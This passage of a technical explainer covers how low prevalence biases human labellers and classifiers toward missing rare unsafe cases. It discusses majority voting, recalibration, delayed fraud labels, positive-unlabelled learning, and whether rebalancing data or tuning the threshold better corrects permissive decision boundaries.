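The hit rate is the share of targets that a person reports, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. In the earlier example, with curves centered on −1 and +1, sensitivity is always 2 and the criterion is the position of the boundary. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the best boundary moves from 0 to 2.3 as prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, so a person whose criterion moves the same way makes as few errors as possible.

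That is sensible for a bet but not for a label, which should record what a case is, whatever the prevalence. Suppose a labeller calls everything below 2.3 safe, and a classifier learns from the same readings. The training data contain no unsafe labels between 0 and 2.3, so the classifier learns that cases there are certainly safe. An engineer who considers misses 99 times as bad as false alarms would want the boundary at 0, but giving misses more weight can't move it there. Real labellers are less consistent, which leaves the classifier some unsafe labels in that range to learn from.

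Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). They measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by a standard deviation. For the criterion, *g* was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one, so the negative sign means people were more prone to miss targets when targets were rare. For sensitivity, *g* was 0.13 and its interval included zero, so people apparently saw targets about as well at low prevalence as at medium prevalence but reported a smaller share of them.

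The shift is large compared with the usual differences between people, but *g* doesn't translate directly into a miss rate. The shift also varied so much between experiments that Caruso and colleagues expect *g* in a new study to fall anywhere between −3.50 and −0.10. Part of this variation came from prevalence, as the shift grew by about 0.05 for each additional percentage point of difference between the two conditions.

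The shift was also larger, by 0.97, in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they were right, although the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Feedback at the end of each block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six estimates of its effect came from one publication.

Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because of publication bias, where small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation, and argue that unpublished results would be unlikely to overturn such a large effect. But they could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the others didn't report enough data. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its average size is less certain. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and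 few were below 1%, as prevalence often is in fraud detection and cancer screening.

Experience doesn't remove the effect. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) asked 24 professional identity-card checkers and 54 other people to compare faces with photographs on cards. Both groups accepted a larger share of the fake cards when only 10% of cards were fake than when half were.

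### When rarity widens the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect and lead people to widen a category. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

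Levari and colleagues named this *prevalence-induced concept change*. It persisted in further experiments when they warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five who did so best. When they raised the prevalence of blue dots from 6% to 50%, the category narrowed. People also widened their categories of threatening faces and unethical research proposals when those became rare. These experiments show that people changed their boundary, but not that the new one was less accurate, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue.

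Feedback largely explains the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues had 51 people judge similar dots both with and without feedback. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people became less likely to call a given dot blue when they had feedback and more likely when they didn't. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback version first didn't widen the rarer category in the version without feedback. They seemed to carry over what they had learned.

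Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggest that people watch different things in the two situations. Suppose someone keeps the boundary at 0 in the bell-curve example while prevalence falls from 50% to 10%:

| In every 100 cases | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 8 | 14 |
| Answers of "unsafe" | 50 | 23 |

A person who gets feedback sees that most mistakes are now false alarms, and starts to demand more evidence to answer "unsafe". A person without feedback sees only that "unsafe" answers have become much less frequent. There may be fewer unsafe cases, or the person may be missing some, and someone who suspects they are missing cases will start to accept weaker evidence.

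The widening is less reliable than the low-prevalence effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) collected judgments of skin lesions from 803 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. With feedback, users were more prone to miss cancers when 20% of the lesions were cancerous than when 50% were. Without feedback, prevalence made no reliable difference. The effect of feedback lasted into the next block of 80 images, even when that block gave no feedback.

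Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, got much the same result with images of blood cells, some of them *blasts*, which are often a sign of leukemia. With feedback, both novices and medical professionals became more prone to missing blasts as prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion reliably. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, used a search task and found that low prevalence led to more misses with feedback and more false alarms without it.

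Labellers don't need feedback to become miss-prone if they already know that unsafe cases are rare. The professionals who began without feedback were miss-prone from the start, possibly because of what they were used to at work. People who label fraud or safety incidents usually know how rare these are, and quality checks often tell them when they are wrong. Both conditions favor the low-prevalence effect over concept change. (Content moderators, whose decisions also become training labels, may be in a similar position.)

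### Why voting can make misses worse

A common way to improve labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer. This works when most people are right about most unsafe cases, but makes the labels worse when they aren't.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, give a simple argument. If each labeller independently recognizes an unsafe case with probability *r*, the majority of three recognizes it with probability

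*r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*).

The first term covers all three being right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. The total is larger than *r* when *r* is above one half and smaller when *r* is below it.

| Miss rate of one labeller | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

The 51.1% is the average share of blasts that students missed in an experiment where they classified blood cells as blasts or normal cells. They practised with feedback but got none in the main part, where the experimenters told them that 10% of the cells were blasts. Epping and colleagues repeatedly drew seven answers for each image and took the majority, which raised the miss rate. In another experiment, where the lowest prevalence was 25%, majority voting lowered the miss rate.

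The table assumes that every unsafe case is equally hard to recognize, but real cases differ. Voting tends to correct occasional mistakes on easy cases and confirm the error on cases that most people miss. Adding labellers can therefore make the labels more consistent while leaving almost no examples of a hard type of failure labelled unsafe.

### A field experiment on labelling

Epping and colleagues then tested three possible remedies on DiagnosUs: changing the feedback, asking for probabilities, and correcting the answers afterwards. They recruited 290 people to classify blood cells. The app gave no feedback on two thirds of the images each person saw, and 20% of these were blasts. The other third were *gold-standard* images. The app revealed the correct answers for these, and people's answers on them determined who won the prize money.

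The experiment had four groups. In two of them, 20% of the gold-standard images were blasts, the same share as in the other images, and in the other two, 50% were. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability on a slider. Epping and colleagues produced a crowd label for each image by averaging nine randomly chosen answers and counting the image as a blast if the average was above 0.5.

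In the groups with 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the normal cells. Crowd labels based on yes/no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Crowd labels based on probabilities missed considerably fewer, because an answer of 0.4 still counts towards the average, whereas a "no" counts as zero.

When the share of blasts in the feedback was raised to 50%, both individuals and crowds missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, even though the images they were labelling hadn't changed. The feedback had changed what people expected to see, which is the low-prevalence effect in reverse. Epping and colleagues suggest that organizations keep two sets of gold-standard cases, one with realistic prevalence to measure performance and another with more unsafe cases to provide feedback.

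The third remedy, *recalibration*, adjusts the probabilities that people gave. It uses the formula

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)) + β

where *w* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one. Epping and colleagues chose α and β to fit the gold-standard images, whose correct labels they knew. They first did this separately for each person, and then again for the crowd averages.

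| Labels from groups with 20% feedback | Individual miss rate | Crowd miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probabilities | 35–40% | well below 28% |
| Probabilities recalibrated for each person | 58% | about 55% |
| The same, then recalibrated for the crowd | n/a | about 9% |

Recalibrating each person made the misses worse, likely because most of these people could tell blasts from normal cells only moderately well. When 20% of cells are blasts, someone with weak evidence should rarely be more than 50% sure that a cell is a blast, just as the best boundary in the bell-curve example misses most unsafe cases. Nine people who each say 40% may together have strong evidence, but their average is still 40%. In one set of crowd labels, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts.

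Recalibrating the crowd averages corrected this. As long as α is positive, the formula keeps the images in the same order, so for yes/no labels it has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the average. The miss rate fell from about 55% to 9%, and the false alarm rate was still only about 3%. In a set of 100 images with 20 blasts, the uncorrected labels would contain 11 misses, while the corrected labels would contain about two misses and two false alarms. The uncorrected boundary was therefore too permissive even if the only goal was to minimize total errors, though the individual recalibration was part of the cause.

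Epping and colleagues also trained convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, on each set of crowd labels and tested them on new images with correct labels. The networks trained on yes/no labels with 20% feedback missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Networks can smooth out some labelling errors if similar images have better labels, but most of the bias remained. With 20% feedback, the networks trained on crowd-recalibrated labels had the lowest miss rate. But their probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels, so recalibrating them again after training could help.

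The experiment used one task, and its 20% prevalence is high compared with fraud or most safety incidents. Recalibration also needs unsafe cases with known labels. Epping and colleagues had 116 different blasts among their gold-standard images, more examples than many organizations have of a rare failure. Even "correct" labels usually come from people. Three pathologists judged the 748 cell images that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe used, and all three agreed on only 547.

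### Failures that nobody labels

Many unsafe cases never reach a labeller. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes how banks learn which payments were fraudulent. Investigators check a limited number of alerts. For all other payments, banks depend on customers to report fraud, and some customers rarely read their statements. If banks record every unreported payment as legitimate, some fraud enters the training data with the wrong label.

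Labels can also arrive late. In a real fraud detection system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. A *chargeback*, a customer's request to reverse a payment, takes longer. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the usual delay at nearly a month. It adds that some chargebacks have nothing to do with fraud, which causes some legitimate payments to be labeled as fraud.

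Suppose a bank trains a classifier on the last 90 days of payments, and every fraud gets its label after exactly 30 days. The fraudulent payments from the last 30 days, a third of the total, will then count as legitimate. The bank could leave out those 30 days, but it would lose its only examples of new kinds of fraud. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes the same trade-off for fraudulent accounts, which may not be recognizable from their behavior until days or weeks after opening.

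Missing labels distort tests as well as training. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes 20 accounts that a fraud detector had flagged. The platform later deactivated all of them, often because of fraud investigations that came after the alert. A test against the labels available at the time of the alerts would have counted correct alerts as false alarms. An engineer might then raise the threshold to eliminate these apparent false alarms, which would make the boundary more permissive.

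*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period" and notes that fraudsters exploit it by changing tactics. If the delay is unrelated to the classifier's decision and the true label, estimates of the classifier's performance are out of date but not otherwise biased, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). Delays in fraud labels rarely meet that condition, because both the investigators' checks and the customers' reports depend on the payment.

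### Correcting for a random shortage of labels

The simplest case is one in which every unsafe case has the same chance *c* of getting a label, and no safe case gets one. Researchers call this *selected completely at random*. A classifier that treats all unlabelled cases as safe then learns the probability that a case has a label, which is

learned probability = *c* × true probability of being unsafe

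because a case must first be unsafe and then receive its label. The correction, which comes from Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, is to divide the learned probability by *c*. Multiplying the threshold by *c* has the same effect.

Without the correction, a threshold of 0.5 on the learned probability acts as a threshold of 0.5/*c* on the true one. If the bank finds 70% of all fraud, *c* is 0.7 and the threshold acts as 0.71. If it finds less than half, no learned probability can reach 0.5, so the classifier flags nothing.

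A threshold that weighs misses against false alarms is less affected, but it still moves. The table uses the bell-curve example again, with a prevalence of 1%. A miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the right threshold is 0.01.

| Share of unsafe cases with a label (*c*) | 0.5 acts as | 0.01 acts as | Miss rate with a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 16% |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.014 | 21% |
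| 40% | above 1 | 0.025 | 30% |
| 10% | above 1 | 0.1 | 58% |

The boundary in the lower rows is too permissive to minimize harm. A bank that knows *c* can easily correct it without retraining the classifier, because multiplying every probability by the same number doesn't change the order in which the classifier ranks payments by suspicion.

Tests on such data need a similar correction. The labelled fraud is a random sample of all fraud, so the measured miss rate is right on average. But measured precision is the true precision multiplied by *c*, because unlabelled fraud that the classifier catches is counted as a false alarm. With *c* at 0.7, a classifier whose alerts are 50% fraud would have a measured precision of 35%.

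*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that the data alone can't determine *c*. If few payments have a fraud label, fraud may be rare or the bank may be missing most of it, and both explanations can fit the data equally well.

One way to estimate *c* is to assume that some kinds of payment are always fraudulent and measure the share of those that are labeled. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this assumption local certainty and says that methods for estimating *c* commonly rely on it. If the most suspicious payments are only 80% likely to be fraudulent, the estimate will be 20% too low. The corrected threshold will then also be too low, making the boundary too cautious.

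The bank could instead investigate a random sample of unlabelled payments, but this is expensive because fraud is rare. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and 70% of those already have a label, about 0.03% of all payments are unlabelled fraud. Investigating 10,000 random unlabelled payments would find about three cases of fraud.

### When the missing labels are not random

In practice, some unsafe cases are much more likely to get a label than others. The constant *c* then becomes a *propensity* *e*(*x*), the chance that an unsafe case with features *x* gets a label, and the learned probability is *e*(*x*) times the true probability. A threshold of *t* on the learned probability is equivalent to a threshold of *t*/*e*(*x*) on the true probability, so the boundary moves by different amounts in different places.

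Suppose customers report 90% of stolen-card fraud but only 20% of scams. A threshold of 0.01 on the learned probability then corresponds to a true probability of 0.011 for stolen cards and 0.05 for scams, so no single threshold is right for both. The ranking is wrong too, because a payment that is 50% likely to be a scam gets a learned probability of 0.1, while one that is 20% likely to involve a stolen card gets 0.18. The problem would not show up in the bank's tests, because unreported scams are also missing from the measured miss rate.

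Labels may also be more common for obvious cases. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) describes a model in which clearer positives are more likely to be labelled. Under this model, unsafe cases near the boundary are the least likely to be labelled. A fraud classifier trained on these labels learns to recognize blatant fraud but treat borderline fraud as legitimate. The low-prevalence effect has a similar result, because a labeller who demands more evidence stops flagging the ambiguous cases first.

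A classifier's own decisions can determine which labels exist. For example, a bank might investigate every payment with a true fraud probability above 0.7 and identify all the fraud among them. Below 0.7, it relies on customers, who report half of the fraud. The bank then trains a new classifier and sets its threshold at 0.5. A payment with a true probability of 0.6 gets a learned probability of 0.3, so the new classifier lets it through. Its boundary ends up at 0.7, where the old one was, and retraining on more data of the same kind will not move it.

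Missing labels can also make the boundary too cautious in the part of the data that covers refused payments. Customers can't dispute a payment that the bank refused, so the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. If the bank records all refused payments as fraud, its old false alarms become unsafe examples, and the next classifier will repeat them. Missing labels therefore make a boundary more permissive only when the bank treats the unlabelled cases as safe.

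*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) studies how to check whether labels are missing at random. When they aren't, existing methods either estimate how likely each case was to be labelled or make strong assumptions about how cases get their labels, according to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, which proposes a weaker assumption. Random audits don't need such assumptions, because the bank sets each payment's chance of being investigated. It can audit more heavily just below the threshold, where unlabelled fraud is likely to be more common, as long as it weights each result to account for that chance. It also has to let a few suspicious payments through at random, and accept the losses, to find out whether the payments it refuses are fraudulent.

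## Is it better to rebalance the data or to move the threshold?

An engineer whose fraud classifier misses too much fraud can change either the training data or the threshold. *Rebalancing* increases the share of fraud in the training data. The engineer can discard honest payments (*undersampling*), copy fraudulent ones (*oversampling*) or generate artificial fraudulent ones. If the classifier estimates probabilities well, rebalancing shifts the boundary just as moving the threshold would, but it also distorts the probabilities. Rebalancing can still help a weak classifier, because it sometimes improves how the classifier ranks cases, and moving the threshold can't change that ranking.

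### The credit-card benchmark

Much of the research on fraud detection uses one public dataset of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent. To protect privacy, its publishers replaced most of the original features with 28 mathematical combinations of them, so only the time and the amount of each payment are readable. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, notes that published results on this dataset run from about 0.70 to above 0.98 on the *F1 score*, which is

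F1 = 2 × frauds caught / (payments flagged + all frauds).

Some of that spread comes from testing errors, such as choosing the threshold on the same payments used to report the result. Almost none of the papers Musayev reviews state their threshold, so Musayev infers that most used the default of 0.5.

### What undersampling does to a probability

Suppose the engineer keeps all the fraud and a random fraction *b* of the honest payments. Among payments that look alike, the number of frauds stays the same and the number of honest payments shrinks to *b* times what it was. The odds of fraud therefore rise by a factor of 1/*b* everywhere. If the true probability is *q*, a classifier trained on the thinned data learns

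*u* = *q* / (*q* + *b*(1 − *q*)).

Solving for *q* recovers the true probability from the classifier's output:

*q* = *b* × *u* / (*b* × *u* + 1 − *u*).

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derived this correction in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (2015), and Elkan had published a more general version in 2001. When *u* is 0.5, the usual threshold on the thinned data, the equivalent threshold on the original data is *b*/(1 + *b*).

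With *b* at 0.01, a payment that is 1% likely to be fraudulent gets an output of 50.3%, so a threshold of 0.5 on the output is equivalent to a threshold of 0.0099 on the actual probability of fraud. In the bell-curve example with 1% prevalence, this moves the boundary from 2.3 to almost exactly 0 and cuts the miss rate from 90% to 16%. The engineer could have got the same boundary by keeping all the data and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0099.

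The cost rule gives *b*/(1 + *b*) as the right threshold when a miss is 1/*b* times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who undersamples and keeps the 0.5 threshold has therefore chosen that cost ratio, perhaps without noticing.

| Honest payments kept (*b*) | A threshold of 0.5 acts as | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| all | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99% | 100 |
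| 1 in 578 | 0.17% | 578 |

The last row shows the rebalancing needed to get equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments in the credit-card dataset. This popular choice treats one missed fraud as equal to 578 false alarms, which a bank would need an unusual reason to do. On data this skewed, a fully balanced classifier will usually be more cautious than the boundary that does the least harm.

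The correction assumes that the engineer discarded honest payments at random and that the classifier's output is accurate. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out that the formula removes the shift caused by discarding payments but doesn't correct the classifier's own errors.

### When rebalancing improves the ranking

Under the formula for *u*, if one payment is more suspicious than another before thinning, it still is afterwards. But a real classifier only estimates these probabilities, and thinning makes the estimates better in one way and worse in another.

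Undersampling stretches the differences between low probabilities. With *b* at 0.01, true probabilities of 1% and 2% become 50% and 67%, which are much easier to tell apart. But the classifier also has less data, so its estimates are noisier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues show that the stretching wins, and the ranking improves, for cases whose true probability *q* satisfies

*b* / (*q* + *b*(1 − *q*))² > *R*

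where *R* is the standard error of the estimates after thinning, divided by the standard error before. If thinning to 1 in 100 triples the standard error, undersampling improves the ranking of cases below about 4.8% and worsens it above.

In one simulation by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, the classifier fitted a bell curve to each class from 1,000 training cases, about 50 of them unsafe. After full balancing, the condition held for 89% of the test cases. Among those, the rank correlation between the estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75. The gain is large, but the classifier was simple and had few unsafe examples to learn from. They concluded that the average benefit is hard to predict because it depends on where the test cases lie.

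The strength of the classifier matters a great deal. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) tested seven classifiers on 73 datasets, after removing those on which a classifier was already nearly perfect. It compared a tuned threshold with several kinds of oversampling, including SMOTE, which creates artificial unsafe examples by interpolating between real ones. The table gives average F1 scores for four of the classifiers. XGBoost and CatBoost are popular programs for *gradient boosting*, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

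| Classifier | Original data, threshold 0.5 | SMOTE, threshold 0.5 | Original data, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Single decision tree | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

For CatBoost, SMOTE and a tuned threshold were equally good. Someone who compared only the first two columns, as many earlier studies did, would have credited SMOTE with an improvement that tuning the threshold also gives. For the neural network, tuning the threshold gave only about half the improvement that SMOTE did, because SMOTE also improved the network's ranking. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, rose from 0.67 to 0.80, while CatBoost's stayed at 0.89. Even with SMOTE, the neural network was far worse than CatBoost without it.

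Elor and Averbuch-Elor therefore advise against rebalancing in general, but say it helps when an engineer has to use a weak classifier or when an older system has a threshold that nobody can change. In the second case, a strong classifier did as well with plain copies of the unsafe examples as with SMOTE.

### Forty-five tasks instead of one

Musayev's study shows how misleading the credit-card dataset can be when it is the only test. The study first compared four common classifiers on this dataset. It trained each on one part of the data, chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on a second part, and measured the results on a third.

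The best classifier was the simplest one, a random forest with no rebalancing and a threshold of 0.5, which had an F1 score of 0.861. Tuning the threshold gave 0.859, and adding SMOTE lowered the score to 0.838. A good random forest may therefore need no adjustment when unsafe examples are rare.

Musayev then repeated the procedure on 45 other tasks, which had 1.5 to 178 safe cases for each unsafe one, and trained 2,025 classifiers in total. The table shows the change in F1 score compared with the same kind of classifier on the original data at a threshold of 0.5.

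| Classifier | Tuned threshold, card fraud | Tuned threshold, 45 tasks | SMOTE and tuned threshold, 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.045 | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Small neural network | +0.015 | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| Random forest | −0.002 | +0.101 | +0.092 |

Tuning the threshold didn't help the random forest on the fraud data, but on the 45 tasks it helped the random forest more than any other classifier. The other three classifiers had similar results on the fraud data and the 45 tasks.

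Combining SMOTE with a tuned threshold gave an average gain of 0.076, against 0.059 for a tuned threshold alone, but the whole difference comes from the neural network. For the other three classifiers, adding SMOTE to a tuned threshold made the result worse. This agrees with what Elor and Averbuch-Elor found four years earlier.

Musayev attributes the random forest's change in rank to threshold tuning helping most at moderate imbalance. The average gain was 0.120 between 15 and 40 safe cases per unsafe one, but only 0.045 above 100, perhaps because so few unsafe cases were left to tune on. The fraud dataset has 577 safe cases per unsafe one, far above the range with the largest gains. But this can't be the full explanation, because logistic regression and gradient boosting gained as much on the fraud data as elsewhere.

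Another reason comes from the F1 formula. Flagging one more payment with a fraud probability of *q* adds 2*q* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score only if *q* is more than half the current F1. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is therefore half the best achievable F1. *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (Kim and Park, 2026) cites this result. For the random forest on the fraud data, half of 0.86 is 0.43, and Musayev's tuned thresholds averaged 0.42, so the default of 0.5 was already close. On a harder task, where the best achievable F1 is 0.4, the threshold should be 0.2, and 0.5 would be much too high.

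This also helps explain why Musayev found, to his surprise, almost no correlation (−0.09) between a classifier's calibration error and how much it would gain from a tuned threshold. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can gain a lot if 0.5 is the wrong threshold for the goal. But the rule doesn't fit every case. Logistic regression had a tuned threshold of 0.12 on the fraud data, while half of its F1 score is 0.38, so its probabilities were probably less accurate.

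The 45 tasks don't represent real-world data well. Thirty are synthetic, and the other fifteen come from only three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. They are enough to refute a general claim based on one dataset, but the average gains may not carry over to other applications.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with more evidence, from a review of 76 papers on SMOTE and its variants and a new benchmark. With several classifiers at their default thresholds, SMOTE beat the original data in 83.5% of comparisons by *G-mean*, the geometric mean of the share of unsafe cases caught and the share of safe cases passed. By AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks unsafe cases above safe ones, SMOTE won only 49.7% of comparisons. So SMOTE usually moved the boundary but didn't usually improve the ranking. With random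 forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without SMOTE gave the better G-mean.

They also tested TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It ranked cases better than the random forest and gradient boosting did, but SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017.

The best evidence for rebalancing is a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which the review describes. Across 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average AUC of each of the four classifiers tested, for instance from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. None of the four was a strong ensemble of trees, so this result also fits the idea that rebalancing mainly helps weak classifiers.

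### The damage to probabilities

Undersampling should raise every probability by a predictable amount, and in medical data it does. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models for ten clinical problems on both the original data and data rebalanced to classes of equal size. The data covered 605,842 patients in all. They measured calibration on patients left out of training. One of their measures, the *calibration intercept*, is roughly the amount to add to a model's log-odds to make its average risk correct. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk.

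The undersampling formula predicts that full balancing will change the intercept by ln *b*, where *b* is the number of unsafe cases divided by the number of safe ones. For many of the models, the actual change was very close to the predicted one.

| Outcome | Prevalence | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes (XGBoost) | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.22 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.11 |
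| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.17 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.74 |
| Elevated ketones (logistic regression) | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.29 |

In the first row, a person with an average risk of 4% would receive a prediction of about 50%. The formula is inaccurate for some of the other models. For weekly episodes of low blood sugar, it gives an intercept change of −2.24, but XGBoost's intercept changed by only −0.90.

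This distortion brought no overall gain in AUC. Across all the models, undersampling made no reliable difference, while copying cases and SMOTE lowered AUC slightly. In one exception, undersampling 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its precision, averaged over thresholds. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, and milder ratios would do less damage.

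SMOTE affects probabilities less predictably. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) compared methods on five datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting. The *calibration error* in the table is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Training data | Calibration error | F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.530 |
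| Original, with class weights | 0.058 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.546 |
| Undersampled | 0.186 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then recalibrated | 0.021 | 0.511 |

The recalibration in the last row is *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed outcomes on held-out data. It corrected the probabilities but also moved the boundary back, which removed the apparent benefit of SMOTE and left the F1 score below that of the original classifier. Anyone who recalibrates after rebalancing therefore still has to choose a threshold.

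Liu recommends class weights because they barely affect calibration. But they also barely changed the F1 score, so they may have preserved calibration only because they had little effect overall.

Undersampling hurt calibration most on a dataset with 34 unsafe cases and 70 times as many safe ones, raising the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the tiny training set, since a classifier trained on another random sample of about 50 cases had nearly the same error. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balancing. The change in prevalence would account for most of the error. An error of 0.395 means an average output of about 0.41, which the undersampling formula converts to 1.0%, close to the true prevalence of 1.4%.

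The formula didn't work for SMOTE, and with gradient boosting it raised the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what unsafe cases look like as well as how many there are, which the formula doesn't allow for. Liu's figures also show that SMOTE inflated the probabilities much less than undersampling did, so a formula that assumes the full shift will overcorrect.

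Recalibration may not always repair the damage. It did in all of Liu's datasets, but a simulation study by Carriero and colleagues, which Intharah and colleagues discuss, found that it sometimes could not. The harm is easy to overlook because researchers on SMOTE rarely measure calibration. None of the 71 experimental studies in the review reported it.

### Thresholds set by money and staff

Thresholds that vary with the payment amount, such as Elkan's 3.8% for $1,000 and 23% for $50, only work if the estimated probabilities are accurate. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection by using Calibrated Probabilities* makes this point about decisions based on expected cost, which saved more money than traditional methods in earlier work.

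Suppose the bank trains its classifier on only 1 in 100 honest payments and forgets to correct the output. A threshold of 3.8% then acts as a true probability of 0.04%. The average payment in the credit-card dataset has a fraud probability of 0.17%, about four times as high, so the bank would refuse some $1,000 payments that are safer than average.

The F1 score has the opposite problem. A threshold of 0.43 makes sense if a miss is about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, whatever the payment amount. For the $1,000 payment in Elkan's example, a miss is about 25 times as bad. Musayev's random forest was nearly optimal by F1 score, but it would be much too permissive for that payment.

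The bank's investigators also need a threshold. If an investigation costs *c* and prevents the loss of the full amount *A*, the bank should investigate whenever *q* × *A* is greater than *c*. With a cost of $10, the threshold for *q* is 1% for a $1,000 payment and 20% for a $50 one. If there are more payments above the threshold than investigators can handle, the bank should start with those with the highest expected loss, *q* × *A*.

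Undersampling can change that order, even though it leaves the order of the probabilities alone:

| Payment | True probability | Expected loss | Uncorrected output (*b* = 0.01) | Apparent expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 2% | $6 | 67% | $201 |
| $100 | 30% | $30 | 98% | $98 |

An investigator with time to check only one of the payments would check the wrong one. The formula for *q* fixes this if the classifier is otherwise accurate.

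Limited staff can make a system permissive regardless of how well it has learned. Suppose a bank processes a million payments a day with the same fraud rate as the credit-card dataset, and its investigators can check 500. There are about 1,730 frauds a day, so even with a perfect classifier, 71% of them would go unchecked. If fraud doubles and the number of investigators stays the same, that figure rises to about 86%. The bank would also have to raise the threshold to keep flagging only 500 payments, so the boundary becomes more permissive as fraud increases.

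With so few checks available, the ranking at the top of the list matters most. On the fraud data, logistic regression and the random forest had the same AUC, 0.973. But if nine in ten alerts had to be real, the random forest could catch 82% of the fraud and logistic regression only 34%.

### Which permissive boundaries are only badly chosen thresholds

An engineer can find out whether moving the threshold is enough by keeping the classifier's scores and trying other thresholds on held-out data. If one of them gives an acceptable balance of misses and false alarms, the boundary was too permissive only because of the threshold. This is likely with a strong classifier at the default threshold of 0.5 when misses are worse than false alarms. CatBoost and XGBoost fit this description in Elor and Averbuch-Elor's experiments, as did the random forest on most of Musayev's tasks. Rebalancing the data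 for such a classifier has no benefit and makes a correction necessary.

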